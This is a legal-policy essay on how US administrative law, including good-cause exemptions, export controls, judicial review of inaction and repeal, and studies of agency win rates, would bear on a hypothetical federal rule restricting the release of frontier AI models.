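A reporting rule requires less proof of harm because it leaves the product on the market and helps the government find out whether a danger exists. Even in the *Benzene* case, Justice Stevens accepted that OSHA could require monitoring at exposure levels below the one it had shown to be dangerous. To justify a reporting rule for AI, an agency would need to show that models might create serious risks, that developers hold relevant information and that the reports would be useful. It would also need a statute authorizing it to require the reports.

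Companies may argue that a requirement to publish the information compels them to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. The D.C. Circuit has extended this lenient test to disclosures with other purposes, such as labels showing which country meat came from.

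Courts are stricter when a company has to state an opinion or take a position on a controversial subject. In 2024 the federal appeals court in San Francisco blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. A rule that made a developer publish "this model poses a catastrophic risk" would invite the same challenge. The agency could more safely require the developer to report that the model, with its safeguards off, gained control of a test network in all 12 attempts. Reports that go only to the government raise less of a free-speech problem and don't give attackers useful details.

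Reporting rules can be slow to adopt. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs White House approval before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. The steps that Mark and Scher list take about 208 days, and a final review can add up to 60 more. The requirement would apply even if there were fewer than ten frontier developers, because the government's regulations presume that a rule of general application affects at least ten. Congress could exempt AI safety reports from this requirement.

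A reporting rule could give the agency the evidence it needs to justify a restriction later, though it would not itself stop the release of a dangerous model.

### Skipping advance comment for good cause

An agency with good cause can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and invites comments afterward. Agencies often skip the comment process. According to a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, about 31% of final rules from late January through July 2025 had no notice and comment (cited in Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026, *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*).

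But courts interpret the exception narrowly. The rule must address an emergency, have a purpose that advance notice would defeat, or be so minor or automatic that comments would be pointless. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the last category covers actions in which the agency has no discretion and rules of little or no interest to the public. The example rule would not qualify as minor.

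The D.C. Circuit's *Jifry v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2004) is the most helpful precedent for an agency worried about a future attack. In January 2003, sixteen months after the September 11 attacks, the government adopted rules without advance comment that required the FAA to revoke the license of any pilot the Transportation Security Administration called a security threat. Two Saudi pilots lost their licenses, although one had last flown his airline's route to the US nine years earlier and the other four years earlier. The judges accepted that delay could expose the country to a "possible imminent hazard". They also read classified intelligence reports that the pilots could not see and found substantial evidence that both were security risks.

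The court was lenient about timing, since the government had waited more than a year before claiming it had no time for public comments. But the threat of more attacks using aircraft was easy to believe after September 11. By the time of the ruling, Congress had also passed a law requiring much the same revocations, so striking down the rule would have achieved little.

The same court was much less generous in *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014). Sorenson gave hard-of-hearing customers free phones that displayed captions, and a public fund paid for the captioning. The FCC feared that people who didn't need captions were using them and would exhaust the fund. It issued interim rules without first taking public comment and effectively required providers to charge at least $75 for a phone (D.C. Circuit, 2014). The court found that the FCC lacked good cause for skipping comment. It also rejected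 the price rule as a defense against "a bogeyman whose existence was never verified" (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2014).

In September 2025, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) sharply limited which drivers from abroad could get commercial licenses. It claimed that a danger on the roads justified immediate action, but admitted that it lacked sufficient evidence linking a driver's home country to crashes. By its own figures, these drivers held about 5% of commercial licenses but were involved in only about 0.2% of fatal crashes. In *Jorge Lujan v. FMCSA* (2025), the D.C. Circuit suspended the rule 45 days after the agency published it.

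The three cases can't be fully reconciled. Schneider (2021) notes that courts disagree about what counts as good cause and how much to defer to the agency's view. *Jifry* involved terrorism and secret intelligence, which probably explains much of the difference. An AI agency that cannot prove harm should expect treatment closer to *Sorenson*, because a claim of emergency needs evidence that the danger is real and urgent. Skipping public comment saves months, but the agency must still support the rule.

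Judge Henderson's dissent in the truck driver case contains a better argument for an AI agency. The government had predicted that advance notice would cause a rush of applications before the limits took effect. Henderson pointed out that the number of commercial licenses states issued had nearly doubled in the month before an earlier deadline. A proposal to restrict open-weight models could cause a similar rush, since a developer might publish its weights before the rule took effect, and nobody could then recall them. The agency would need evidence of an actual risk, such as a developer's plan to release a dangerous model next month. A 90-day rule covering only open-weight models of that kind would be much easier to defend than the full example rule.

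Courts may also rule too late to matter. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit dismissed a challenge to an interim rule that delayed pollution controls at steel plants, because the EPA had since taken comments and issued a final rule. Hart-Curran and Kranz quote the court as saying that, even if the EPA had lacked good cause, "we could provide no meaningful relief". An agency could restrict AI models for several months under a weak claim of emergency, then replace the rule before judges decided whether the claim was valid. A developer's main protection would be a court order quickly suspending the rule, as in the truck driver case.

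### Military and foreign affairs rules

The exception for military and foreign affairs functions doesn't require an emergency, but the rule must actually involve those functions. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI could qualify, but a 2026 ruling on immigration appeals makes that look optimistic. The Justice Department had changed the appeals process without advance comment, arguing partly that immigration concerns foreign affairs. Hart-Curran and Kranz report that a federal judge in Washington rejected this argument because it would have exempted essentially every immigration rule. The government has appealed.

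A rule about an American company's American customers would not become foreign policy just because foreign spies and soldiers use AI. A rule on sharing dangerous test results with allied governments would have a better claim to the foreign affairs exception. The exception removes only the comment process, so a court could still review the rule's evidence and reasoning.

### Two statutes with their own exemptions

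Regulations under the Defense Production Act are exempt from the APA's rulemaking procedures, but the Act has its own. Officials must normally allow at least 30 days for comments and answer them in writing. In urgent circumstances, they may issue a temporary regulation before taking comments. Courts can still review the regulations, and the Act probably doesn't authorize the example rule.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives officials much more freedom by exempting most export-control decisions from the APA's procedures and its provisions for judicial review. An exporter therefore can't use the APA to argue that the evidence was weak or the explanation poor. It can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that officials clearly exceeded their powers, but the Supreme Court noted in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) that the second kind of claim rarely succeeds.

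The Commerce Department used this freedom for AI on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its AI diffusion rule controlled exports of advanced chips and certain closed model weights, which developers keep private. Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025) reports that the rule technically took effect immediately, but companies did not have to comply with most of it for 120 days, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025).

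The control on weights, much like the example rule, applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The department did not need to prove in court that such models were dangerous or show that the benefits of the control exceeded its costs. It acted because officials judged the controls necessary for national security and foreign policy.

The rule was almost as easy to drop as it had been to issue. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Officials argued that it would slow American innovation and offend countries that faced limits on buying chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the bureau told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a formal rescission and a replacement later.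 The government then added an entry titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" to its list of planned rules (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

Because the decision was exempt from APA review, supporters of the controls could not use the APA to make the new administration justify it, just as opponents could not have used it against the original rule. Such an exemption makes a policy easier to adopt but does not protect it from the next President. Ordinary rulemaking would have been much slower, but it would have left a public record and a reviewable decision that later officials could not simply have ignored.

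Export controls also could not replace the example rule. They cover transfers to other countries and, in some cases, to foreign nationals inside the US, but they don't regulate sales to American customers. The diffusion rule covered model weights but didn't stop developers from letting foreign customers use a model through a website. It also left out open-weight models, even though publishing weights online makes them available in every country.

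### What licensing costs

A licensing requirement can protect established companies from competition. NuScale, which designs small nuclear reactors, has said it spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for federal approval. Few new companies could afford that. Large companies can also afford lawyers and lobbyists to influence the licensing criteria, and may support tests that suit their own products.

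The effect on AI companies would depend heavily on the training compute threshold at which the rules apply. If tests and paperwork cost $20 million per model, they would add 2% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to develop, but 20% for a newcomer that spent $100 million. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, a company that could not afford to train above that level would pay nothing. The agency could also run a public testing laboratory and charge fees based on revenue. These measures would reduce large companies' advantage but not remove it, especially over groups that give their models away and have no sales to cover the cost.

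Delay is the other serious drawback. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the stricter drug law of 1962 had reduced the number of new drugs by more than half. Critics replied that the number had started falling earlier and had also fallen in other countries. E-cigarettes are a more recent example. Congress told the FDA to decide each tobacco application within 180 days, but by January 2025, more than four years after the deadline for applying, the agency had authorized only 34 e-cigarette products. Many of the other products deserved refusal, so the total does not show how many useful products the FDA kept from smokers.

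Officials also have a reason to be too cautious. Everyone will know if they approve a model that helps cause a disaster, but patients harmed by a cyberattack may never find out that a delayed model would have helped their hospital repair its network. Congress could counter this by setting a deadline for the review and deciding what happens if the agency misses it. Automatic approval would protect developers from delay, but it might release a dangerous model because the agency had too few testers. Automatic refusal would give officials little reason to hurry. It might be better to allow supervised release to selected customers while the agency finishes its review.

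### What exemptions remove

Officials can use an exemption against a company or person they dislike, or make a mistake that nobody outside the government has a chance to correct. After the 2003 pilot rule, the president of a 66,000-member pilots' union complained of "secretive, unaccountable government conduct" (Los Angeles Times, *Security Rule Lets Pilot Licenses Be Revoked Without a Hearing*). The Federal Aviation Administration published its answers to public comments on the rule in May 2005, more than two years after adopting it (*Ineligibility for an Airman Certificate Based on Security Grounds*, 2005).

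The risk is especially serious for AI because the government buys models from the companies it might regulate. Judge Lin could find the Pentagon's case against Anthropic pretextual only because the law let her examine the Pentagon's reasons.

Congress can let agencies act fast without removing judicial review altogether. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would pair its emergency orders with a prompt hearing and court review of any final order. A judge could read secret evidence privately, as the court did in *Jifry*, while the developer received a summary detailed enough that it could respond.

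## When an agency refuses to act or repeals a rule

Critics of administrative law often complain that judicial review favors inaction, and they are largely right about agencies that do nothing. An agency that issues the example rule must defend its authority, evidence and reasons in court, while an agency that never starts work on the rule usually has nothing to defend. Agencies that repeal a rule already in force mostly don't get this advantage.

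### Declining to enforce

In the early 1980s, prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection asked the FDA to act against the use of certain drugs in executions, arguing that nobody had shown the drugs to be safe and effective for that purpose. The FDA refused. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), all nine Supreme Court justices ruled for the FDA, and the majority held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

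Justice Rehnquist reasoned that an agency can't pursue every violation, so it has to weigh its budget, its other priorities and its chances of success, which judges are poorly equipped to do. He also reasoned that an agency that declines to act isn't coercing anyone. Congress can overcome the presumption against judicial review by giving the agency guidelines for enforcement. The Court left open whether the presumption applies when an agency adopts a general policy so extreme that it abandons its duties.

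Justice Marshall agreed with the result but thought the presumption went too far. According to ELR's *Heckler v. Chaney*, a summary of the case, he would have let courts review these decisions under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, which agencies would normally pass.

A new administration that disliked the example rule could therefore leave it in place and stop enforcing it, as officials did with the AI diffusion rule. But this would protect developers less than a repeal. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so the next administration could seek them for a release that its predecessor had ignored.

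### Duties and delays

Section 706 of the APA also requires courts to compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups sued the Bureau of Land Management under this provision. Congress had told the bureau to keep certain land in Utah suitable for preservation as wilderness, and the groups said it was letting off-road vehicles ruin the land. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that courts can order only a discrete action that the law requires, such as issuing a particular rule, and can't supervise how well an agency pursues a broad goal. A court therefore couldn't use a law directing an agency to "promote the safe development of AI" to order the agency to issue the example rule.

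If the law does require an answer but sets no date, judges ask whether the delay is unreasonable. Most use the factors from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), a D.C. Circuit case:

- The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason", and a timetable set by Congress can show what is reasonable.
- Delay is less tolerable when human health is at stake than when only money is.
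- The court considers who is suffering from the delay, and how badly.
- It also considers what other work the agency would have to put off.
- Nobody has to show that the agency acted in bad faith.

These factors leave agencies a lot of time. In 1993 the advocacy group Public Citizen and a union asked OSHA to tighten its limit on hexavalent chromium, an industrial chemical. OSHA accepted that the existing limit left workers at risk of lung cancer, but repeatedly missed its own target dates. A federal appeals court declined to intervene in 1998, then ordered OSHA to act in December 2002. The new limit came out in 2006. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Biber, 2008) describes judicial review of inaction as "often doctrinally incoherent and unclear", and cases like this make it hard to predict when a court will order an agency to act.

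### *Massachusetts v. EPA*

Anyone may petition an agency to issue, change or repeal a rule. Murphy notes in an article on agency refusals that the APA requires an agency to give prompt notice when it denies a petition, which implies that agencies may deny them. A denial gives a court a decision and some reasons to examine.

In October 1999, 19 organizations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) describes how the EPA denied the petition in August 2003, relying on a legal memorandum to conclude that it had no such power. The EPA added that it would not regulate even if it could, because it preferred voluntary programs, thought regulating cars alone would be piecemeal, and worried about weakening the President's position in negotiations with developing countries.

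The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set standards for vehicle emissions that, in the Administrator's judgment, contribute to air pollution that may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act and that the EPA's other reasons for refusing to regulate them were unrelated to the judgment Congress had asked for. The EPA could refuse if it found no danger or reasonably explained why it couldn't decide, for example because the science was too uncertain, but not because it thought regulation was bad policy.

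The Court did not order the EPA to find a danger, and it described review of an agency's refusal to make a rule as extremely limited and highly deferential. The EPA made the finding in December 2009, more than ten years after the petition, and issued the first standards in 2010. Schwentker (2008) argues in *Mandating Unfunded Mandates* that agencies may still refuse to make a rule because they lack the money.

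### Petitioning for the example rule

Suppose a group of hospitals petitions the Commerce Department for the example rule, under an invented law that lets the department restrict dangerous models.

The hospitals must first show standing, which is harder for them than for a developer. They need evidence that untested models substantially increase their own risk of attack, and that the rule would probably reduce it. A state might have an easier time, because in *Massachusetts* the Court made standing easier for the state to show than for a private person, partly because the state owned much of the threatened coast. But in *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court held 8–1 that two states lacked standing to demand more immigration arrests, so a state shouldn't count on that advantage.

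The rest of the case depends on how the department responds. If it doesn't respond, the hospitals can argue only that it is taking too long, and a court is unlikely to agree within the first year or two. If the department says it has no authority over AI models, the hospitals have their best chance, because under *Loper Bright* the judge would not defer to that view.

If the department instead says it prefers the voluntary White House Accord, whether that reason is good enough depends mostly on the wording of the statute. It probably is if the law says the Secretary "may" restrict dangerous models. But if the law is worded like the Clean Air Act, relying on that preference would repeat the EPA's mistake.

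The hospitals could also attack the department's facts, but showing that their own evidence is better would not be enough. In *American Horse Protection Association v. Lyng* (1987), the Agriculture Department had refused to tighten its rules on devices that trainers attach to the legs of show horses. A study the department had funded found that devices the rules allowed were injuring horses. The D.C. Circuit rejected the refusal because the department had barely explained why it refused despite the study. The hospitals would want similar evidence, ideally government tests that contradict the department's stated reason for waiting. Even then, they would probably win only a new decision, and the department could refuse again with a better explanation.

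### Changing a policy

A repeal is much easier to challenge than a refusal. The APA treats repealing a rule as rulemaking, so the agency must normally use notice and comment and give reasons. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court held that NHTSA had not adequately explained its repeal of a rule. In later cases, courts have explained how good an agency's reasons must be.

For years the Federal Communications Commission did not punish broadcasters for a single unplanned swear word. In 2004 it changed that policy, then applied the new one to two live awards shows on Fox. An appeals court thought the commission had not justified the change, but the Supreme Court disagreed 5–4 in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). Justice Scalia wrote that an agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the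 old. The agency must explain itself in more detail when the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings or when people have seriously relied on the old policy.

Suppose the agency issues the example rule in 2027 after finding that its hacking tests predict real attacks. If new officials want to repeal the rule in 2029 because they think the tests don't predict attacks, they must address the evidence behind the earlier finding. Courts accept that elections change priorities, so the repeal is easier to defend if the officials accept the finding but care more about avoiding delays to useful models, provided the statute lets them make that choice.

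*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned DACA, a program that shielded from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the US as children and let them work. The department ended it in 2017 because the Attorney General considered it illegal. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the decision was arbitrary. The legal objection was mainly to the work permits and other benefits, but the department had not considered ending those and keeping the protection from deportation. It had also ignored people who had enrolled in degrees, started businesses or bought homes in reliance on the program. The Court refused to apply the *Heckler* presumption, because DACA did more than decline to enforce the law.

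An agency repealing the example rule would likewise need to discuss keeping part of it, perhaps by requiring tests without making release depend on the results. It should also consider the testing companies that had built laboratories to meet the rule, though it could decide that their losses were worth accepting.

### The 2026 greenhouse gas repeal

The best current test of these principles is the EPA's repeal of its 2009 endangerment finding, together with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The EPA announced the repeal on February 12, 2026. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the final rule, gives three main grounds:

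- The Clean Air Act's vehicle section covers only pollution that causes harm through local or regional exposure, and the EPA should not have made the finding separately from the standards.
- Climate policy is a major question, and Congress has not clearly authorized the EPA to decide it.
- The standards are futile. The EPA estimates that eliminating all greenhouse gases from US vehicles would reduce warming by about 0.037°C and sea level rise by 1.4 centimeters by 2100.

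The EPA had also proposed to reject the 2009 scientific findings, but dropped that ground. It said it was making no new finding on climate science and wasn't relying on its own cost-benefit analysis.

This approach reduces what the EPA has to prove. If it had disputed the science, *Fox* would have required a detailed answer to the evidence it accepted in 2009. The legal grounds need little evidence, but judges will rule on them without deferring to the EPA. Under *Chenery*, if those grounds fail, the agency's lawyers also can't rely on doubts about the science instead.

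The biggest obstacle is *Massachusetts*. The EPA argues in a fact sheet that the 2007 decision settled only that greenhouse gases are "air pollutants" and did not address the reasoning behind the later finding. That reading is possible, and the Supreme Court held in 2014 that these gases need not count as pollutants throughout the Act. But *Massachusetts* concerned the same section and the same use of it, so a lower court would have difficulty adopting the EPA's view.

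The futility argument also fits poorly with a statute whose test is whether emissions "contribute" to pollution. The EPA points out that 0.037°C is about a quarter of the recent variability in global temperature measurements, but this shows only that the effect would be hard to detect, not that it would be harmless. According to the Congressional Research Service, US vehicles produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gases in 2005, more than nearly every country. If that share were too small to matter, almost every source of emissions would be too.

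On reliance, the EPA argues that *Regents* can't require it to keep, or even phase out, a program that Congress never authorized. That argument is persuasive if the EPA is right about its authority. If the EPA is wrong, it has only the futility ground left, and it would have to show that it gave proper weight to the people who had relied on the standards.

The Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026) tracks the lawsuits, which the D.C. Circuit is hearing together. The challengers include Massachusetts and 24 other states and territories. E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts* reports that environmental groups have objected to modeling and analysis in the final rule. The EPA did some of that modeling after it had received comments. On October 5, 2026, the court refused to suspend the repeal or to pause the case while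 the EPA considered requests to reconsider. It gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments. The court had not ruled on the merits by early December, and legal observers quoted by the law firm Bracewell (2026) expect the case to reach the Supreme Court.

Officials might call the example rule futile because attackers can use foreign models. With the invented figures from Section 6, the rule reduces the yearly chance of disaster by 0.42 percentage points, assuming attackers have no substitute in 70% of cases. If that share fell to 10%, the reduction would be only 0.06 points, well below the 0.31 needed to justify the cost. Good evidence of such a change would be a sound reason for repeal.

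### Issuing, refusing and repealing the same rule

| Decision | What the agency must show | How closely courts look | What a successful challenger usually gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue the rule | Legal authority, any finding of danger the statute requires, and good reasons | Ordinary review | The court sets the rule aside |
| Refuse a petition for it | A short explanation that fits the statute | Very lightly | A new decision, which may be another refusal |
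| Never consider it | Nothing, unless a law requires action | Usually not at all | At most, an order to decide |
| Repeal it | Good reasons, with an answer to earlier findings, reliance and obvious alternatives | Ordinary review | The rule comes back into force |

The imbalance comes more from other parts of the law than from deference to the agency's view of the facts, which can protect a rule as well as a refusal. Congress often writes that an agency "may" regulate, which makes refusing lawful whatever the evidence. A developer whose product a rule blocks has standing almost automatically, while people who might suffer from a future attack often don't. And if officials never take up the subject, a judge has no decision, record or explanation to examine.

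Courts' light review of agency refusals can also protect existing regulation. The EPA rejected petitions to reconsider the endangerment finding in 2010 and 2022, both times without notice and comment, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the 2010 denials. Judicial review therefore favors the status quo, which means inaction only where no rule exists yet, as with frontier models at the end of 2026.

### Is the imbalance justified?

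Defenders of lighter review for agency inaction argue that courts are poorly placed to set an agency's priorities. If a judge orders an agency to answer one petition within six months, its staff must put off other work that may be more urgent, and the judge sees only the case before the court. Defenders also argue that a company should be free to sell its product unless the government can justify stopping it, so courts should review a ban more closely than a decision not to regulate.

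Critics reply that the harm people suffer without regulation also matters. A patient whose hospital shuts down after a cyberattack, for example, may have had no way to avoid that harm. If Congress has passed a law to protect that patient, an agency that ignores the law defies Congress as much as one that exceeds its powers.

The argument about priorities is convincing for enforcement and for choosing which subjects to study. It is weaker once an agency has studied a petition and rejected it, because the agency has already done most of the work and explaining the decision takes little more. The argument about liberty is also weaker where Congress has already decided that the danger justifies regulation. Marshall's approach in *Heckler*, under which courts would review these decisions but allow agencies wide discretion, seems better than refusing to review them.

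### What a mandatory duty changes

Congress can remove much of the imbalance by requiring a rule. The invented clause in Section 2 says that the Secretary "shall" prohibit the release of untested models. Under *Norton*, that is a discrete duty a court can enforce, though the court could not choose the safety criteria. But the clause sets no date, so a court would still judge any delay by the lenient factors. Adding "within 18 months" would make a violation much easier to prove.

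A mandatory duty can also prevent an agency from reversing a decision. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires the EPA to propose a rule within 24 months of deciding to regulate a contaminant. In 2011, the EPA decided to regulate perchlorate, a chemical in rocket fuel, but it withdrew that decision in 2020. In *NRDC v. Regan* (2023), the D.C. Circuit held that the law did not allow the withdrawal. The invented clause would similarly let a new Secretary change the criteria but not abolish the requirement.

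Even when a statute sets a deadline, a court may not enforce it. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the FDA had missed its 180-day deadline for deciding on generic drugs. The D.C. Circuit refused to order faster decisions for the company that sued, because this would only have moved it ahead of other applicants. Agencies also dispute what their duties are. Law360's *DC Circ. To Decide If EPA Needs Stricter Incineration Rules* describes a pending case in which environmental groups say the EPA has refused for 25 years to set standards that Congress required for all types of incinerators.

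Congress can avoid some of these lawsuits by specifying what happens if the agency does nothing. In 1984 it told the EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous waste, and provided that a ban on burying untreated waste would take effect automatically if the EPA missed its deadlines. This gave industry a reason to want the standards on time. An AI law could likewise bar the release of models above 10^26 operations from a set date unless the Secretary had issued testing rules by then. But a slow agency, or one that opposed the law, could hold up every new model above that threshold by not issuing the rules, so Congress should also name temporary tests that developers could use until then.

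## How often rules fail in court and how long they take

Federal agencies win most of their cases in the appeals courts, but their average win rate is a poor guide to the example rule's chances. Agencies choose which rules to issue and opponents choose which to challenge, so the cases that reach court are not a random sample.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose an agency is considering 70 strong rules, each with an 80% chance in court, and 30 weak ones, each with a 40% chance. If it issues them all and every one is challenged, it can expect to win 68% of the cases. Now suppose judges become stricter and the chances fall to 70% and 30%. If the agency responds by issuing only the strong rules, it can expect to win 70%, a better record even though every rule has become harder to defend.

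### Win rates before *Loper Bright*

Barnett and Walker (2017), in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, collected published appeals court decisions from 2003 through 2013 that mentioned *Chevron*. In the 1,558 instances where judges reviewed an agency's reading of a statute it administers, the agency won 71% of the time. It won 77.4% of the time when the judges applied *Chevron*, 56.0% when they applied *Skidmore* and gave its view only as much weight as they found it persuasive, and 38.5% when they decided entirely for themselves.

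Agencies won almost 40 percentage points more often when judges deferred than when they did not, but deference may not explain the whole gap. Judges had some freedom to choose the standard, and a judge who already thought the agency was wrong could find a reason not to defer. The gap was also much smaller at the Supreme Court, where an earlier study by William Eskridge and Lauren Baer found win rates of 76.2%, 73.5% and 66.0% under the same three approaches.

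The study could also miss some of *Chevron*'s effect. Barnett and Walker, who had both litigated such cases, note that companies often didn't sue because they expected the court to defer to the agency, so the data don't include those agency victories. The study also left out district courts, unpublished decisions and cases that didn't cite *Chevron*.

A much larger study, *Deference Realities* (Stiglitz 2026), found little sign that deference matters. It used language models trained on experts' labels to sort through about 500,000 published decisions. From 1920 to 2020, agencies' readings of statutes prevailed in 58% of appeals court cases and 50% of Supreme Court cases. Win rates did not consistently rise after courts became more deferential in the late 1930s, or after *Chevron* in 1984. Stiglitz suggests that busy generalist judges tend to side with agencies regardless of the doctrine,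 and that judges who care strongly about a case can usually get around the doctrine.

The two studies conflict less than they seem, because one compares cases decided under different standards in the same years, while the other compares different periods. If agencies responded to *Chevron* by adopting bolder readings of statutes, their win rate could have stayed flat even though deference was helping them. Stiglitz acknowledges this and tests how much unlitigated disputes could matter. For the change in the 1930s, if 25% of disputes stayed out of court beforehand and 40% afterward, the true effect could range from a 14-point fall to an 11-point rise.

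Nobody knows what share of rules are challenged in court. A former head of the EPA said in the 1980s that challengers had litigated 80% of its rules over the previous ten years. Later research by Cary Coglianese and Daniel Walters suggests a lower rate. The rate depends heavily on which rules are counted. The EPA published more than 500 final rules in 2011 but classed only 40 as significant.

The example rule would certainly end up in court. If it cost developers $400 million a year and a lawsuit cost $1 million, suing would be worthwhile even with only a 1-in-400 chance of avoiding one year of those costs.

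### Counts since *Loper Bright*

Courts cited *Loper Bright* more than 400 times in its first six months, according to *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025). Far fewer decisions have depended on it. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era* analyzes 91 federal decisions that applied the ruling in substance during roughly its first 14 months. Agencies won on the meaning of the statute in 57% of them, compared with about 70% under *Chevron*.

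The Center, which favors stronger regulation, sees a significant increase in judges second-guessing agencies. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), a reply from a group that opposed *Chevron*, accepts the figures but argues that judges are correcting agencies that had exceeded their powers. Lucero's *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (2026) reports the Justice Department's statement that appeals courts have mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The department defends agencies in court, so it has a reason to emphasize their victories, but 57% is consistent with "mostly".

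The drop may be smaller than it looks. If the 91 cases were a random sample, the margin of error would put the win rate between about 47% and 67%. The cases also come from a period when agencies were defending statutory readings they had adopted while *Chevron* was still in force. Future agencies will choose more cautious readings, so the win rate may recover even if judges become no more sympathetic to agencies.

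In the 91 cases, agencies did best when the court found that Congress had given them discretion, and worst when it found the statute unambiguous. They did about equally well whether or not the judges discussed the *Skidmore* factors. An AI agency would therefore gain more from an express delegation, like the invented clause in Section 2, than from a long record of consistent interpretation.

### Judges' politics

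In *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, Miles and Sunstein (2008) asked whether judges' politics affect how they review an agency's facts and reasoning. They examined 653 appeals court cases from 1996 to 2006 involving the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). They generally classed an agency's decision as liberal if a company challenged it and conservative if a union or public interest group did.

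| Judges appointed by | Votes to uphold liberal decisions | Votes to uphold conservative decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic Presidents | 72% | 55% |
| Republican Presidents | 58% | 72% |

The differences were larger when a panel's three judges were all Democratic or all Republican. Judges on all-Democratic panels voted to uphold liberal decisions 43 percentage points more often than conservative ones. Judges on all-Republican panels voted to uphold liberal decisions 29 points less often than conservative ones. The differences were much smaller on mixed panels.

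Selection bias is less of a problem for this comparison than for an overall win rate, because courts assign judges to panels largely at random, so both groups of judges should see similar cases. Some bias remains because challengers can sometimes choose a circuit they expect to favor them. Employers also brought most of the labor board cases, so 94% of the board's decisions in the sample counted as liberal.

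The pattern has continued at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), according to Bloomberg Government's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB's Court Tests*. The board won nearly 75% of 187 contested appeals from March 2021 onward, but its success varied with the mix of Republican and Democratic appointees in each circuit. In those cases, courts reviewed rulings on particular disputes, which usually involve less money and less novel law than a national rule.

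Under Miles and Sunstein's method, the example rule would count as a "liberal" decision if a developer challenged it. On their figures, a Republican appointee would be 14 percentage points less likely than a Democratic appointee to vote to uphold it, but still more likely than not to do so. AI safety may divide judges less clearly along party lines than pollution or unions do, because the parties' positions on it are less settled.

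### Cost-benefit analysis in court

*Judicial Review of Agency Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Cecot and Viscusi, 2015) examines 38 appeals court decisions since the mid-1980s. Judges accepted the agency's whole analysis in almost 60% of them. In the rest, they criticized at least part of it, usually for missing costs or alternatives, poor assumptions, or undisclosed methods.

These figures cover only a narrow group of cases. Executive agencies issue about 30 rules a year with this kind of analysis, excluding rules that mainly transfer money. Challengers attack only some of those analyses, presumably the weaker ones. The cases came from keyword searches, which would tend to miss decisions that barely mentioned the analysis. Judges who criticized an analysis did not always rule against the agency, because they sometimes treated the error as harmless.

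### Estimating the example rule's chances

None of these studies measures the chance that a large new safety rule will survive every objection. The agency has to win on every objection that could overturn the rule. Suppose an agency with a clear AI statute and a careful record had an 85% chance of winning on legal authority, 80% on evidence and reasoning, and 85% on costs. If the three outcomes were independent, the rule would survive 58% of the time. If a panel that accepted the agency's weakest argument always accepted the others too, the figure would be 80%. The actual figure would probably be between the two, because a panel that sides with the agency on one issue is more likely to side with it on the others.

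About two in three seems a reasonable guess for that version of the rule's chance of surviving judicial review. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, the major questions doctrine might reduce the agency's chance of winning on authority to 10%. The rule's overall chance could then be no higher than that, however good the evidence.

### Whether review makes agencies slow or timid

In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that rulemaking had "ossified" because courts, the White House and Congress demanded so much analysis and explanation that agencies took years over each rule. In his account, agencies also left outdated rules alone, or avoided rulemaking by using guidance and individual cases. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst had already described something similar at NHTSA, the car safety agency. After early defeats in court, it shifted from writing new safety standards to recalls, which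 were easier to defend.

In a 2012 study of the Interior Department from 1950 to 1990, the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and the law professor Jason Webb Yackee found only modest signs of ossification. The department continued to issue many rules fairly quickly, even under the threat of lawsuits. Their earlier study of rules from many agencies between 1983 and 2006 found that procedural requirements were not generally associated with slower rulemaking.

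Their results are good evidence that ordinary rulemaking still works, but weaker evidence about the rules McGarity had in mind, because the Interior Department writes many routine rules, such as those that set hunting seasons. A count of finished rules also leaves out the ones that officials did not dare to start.

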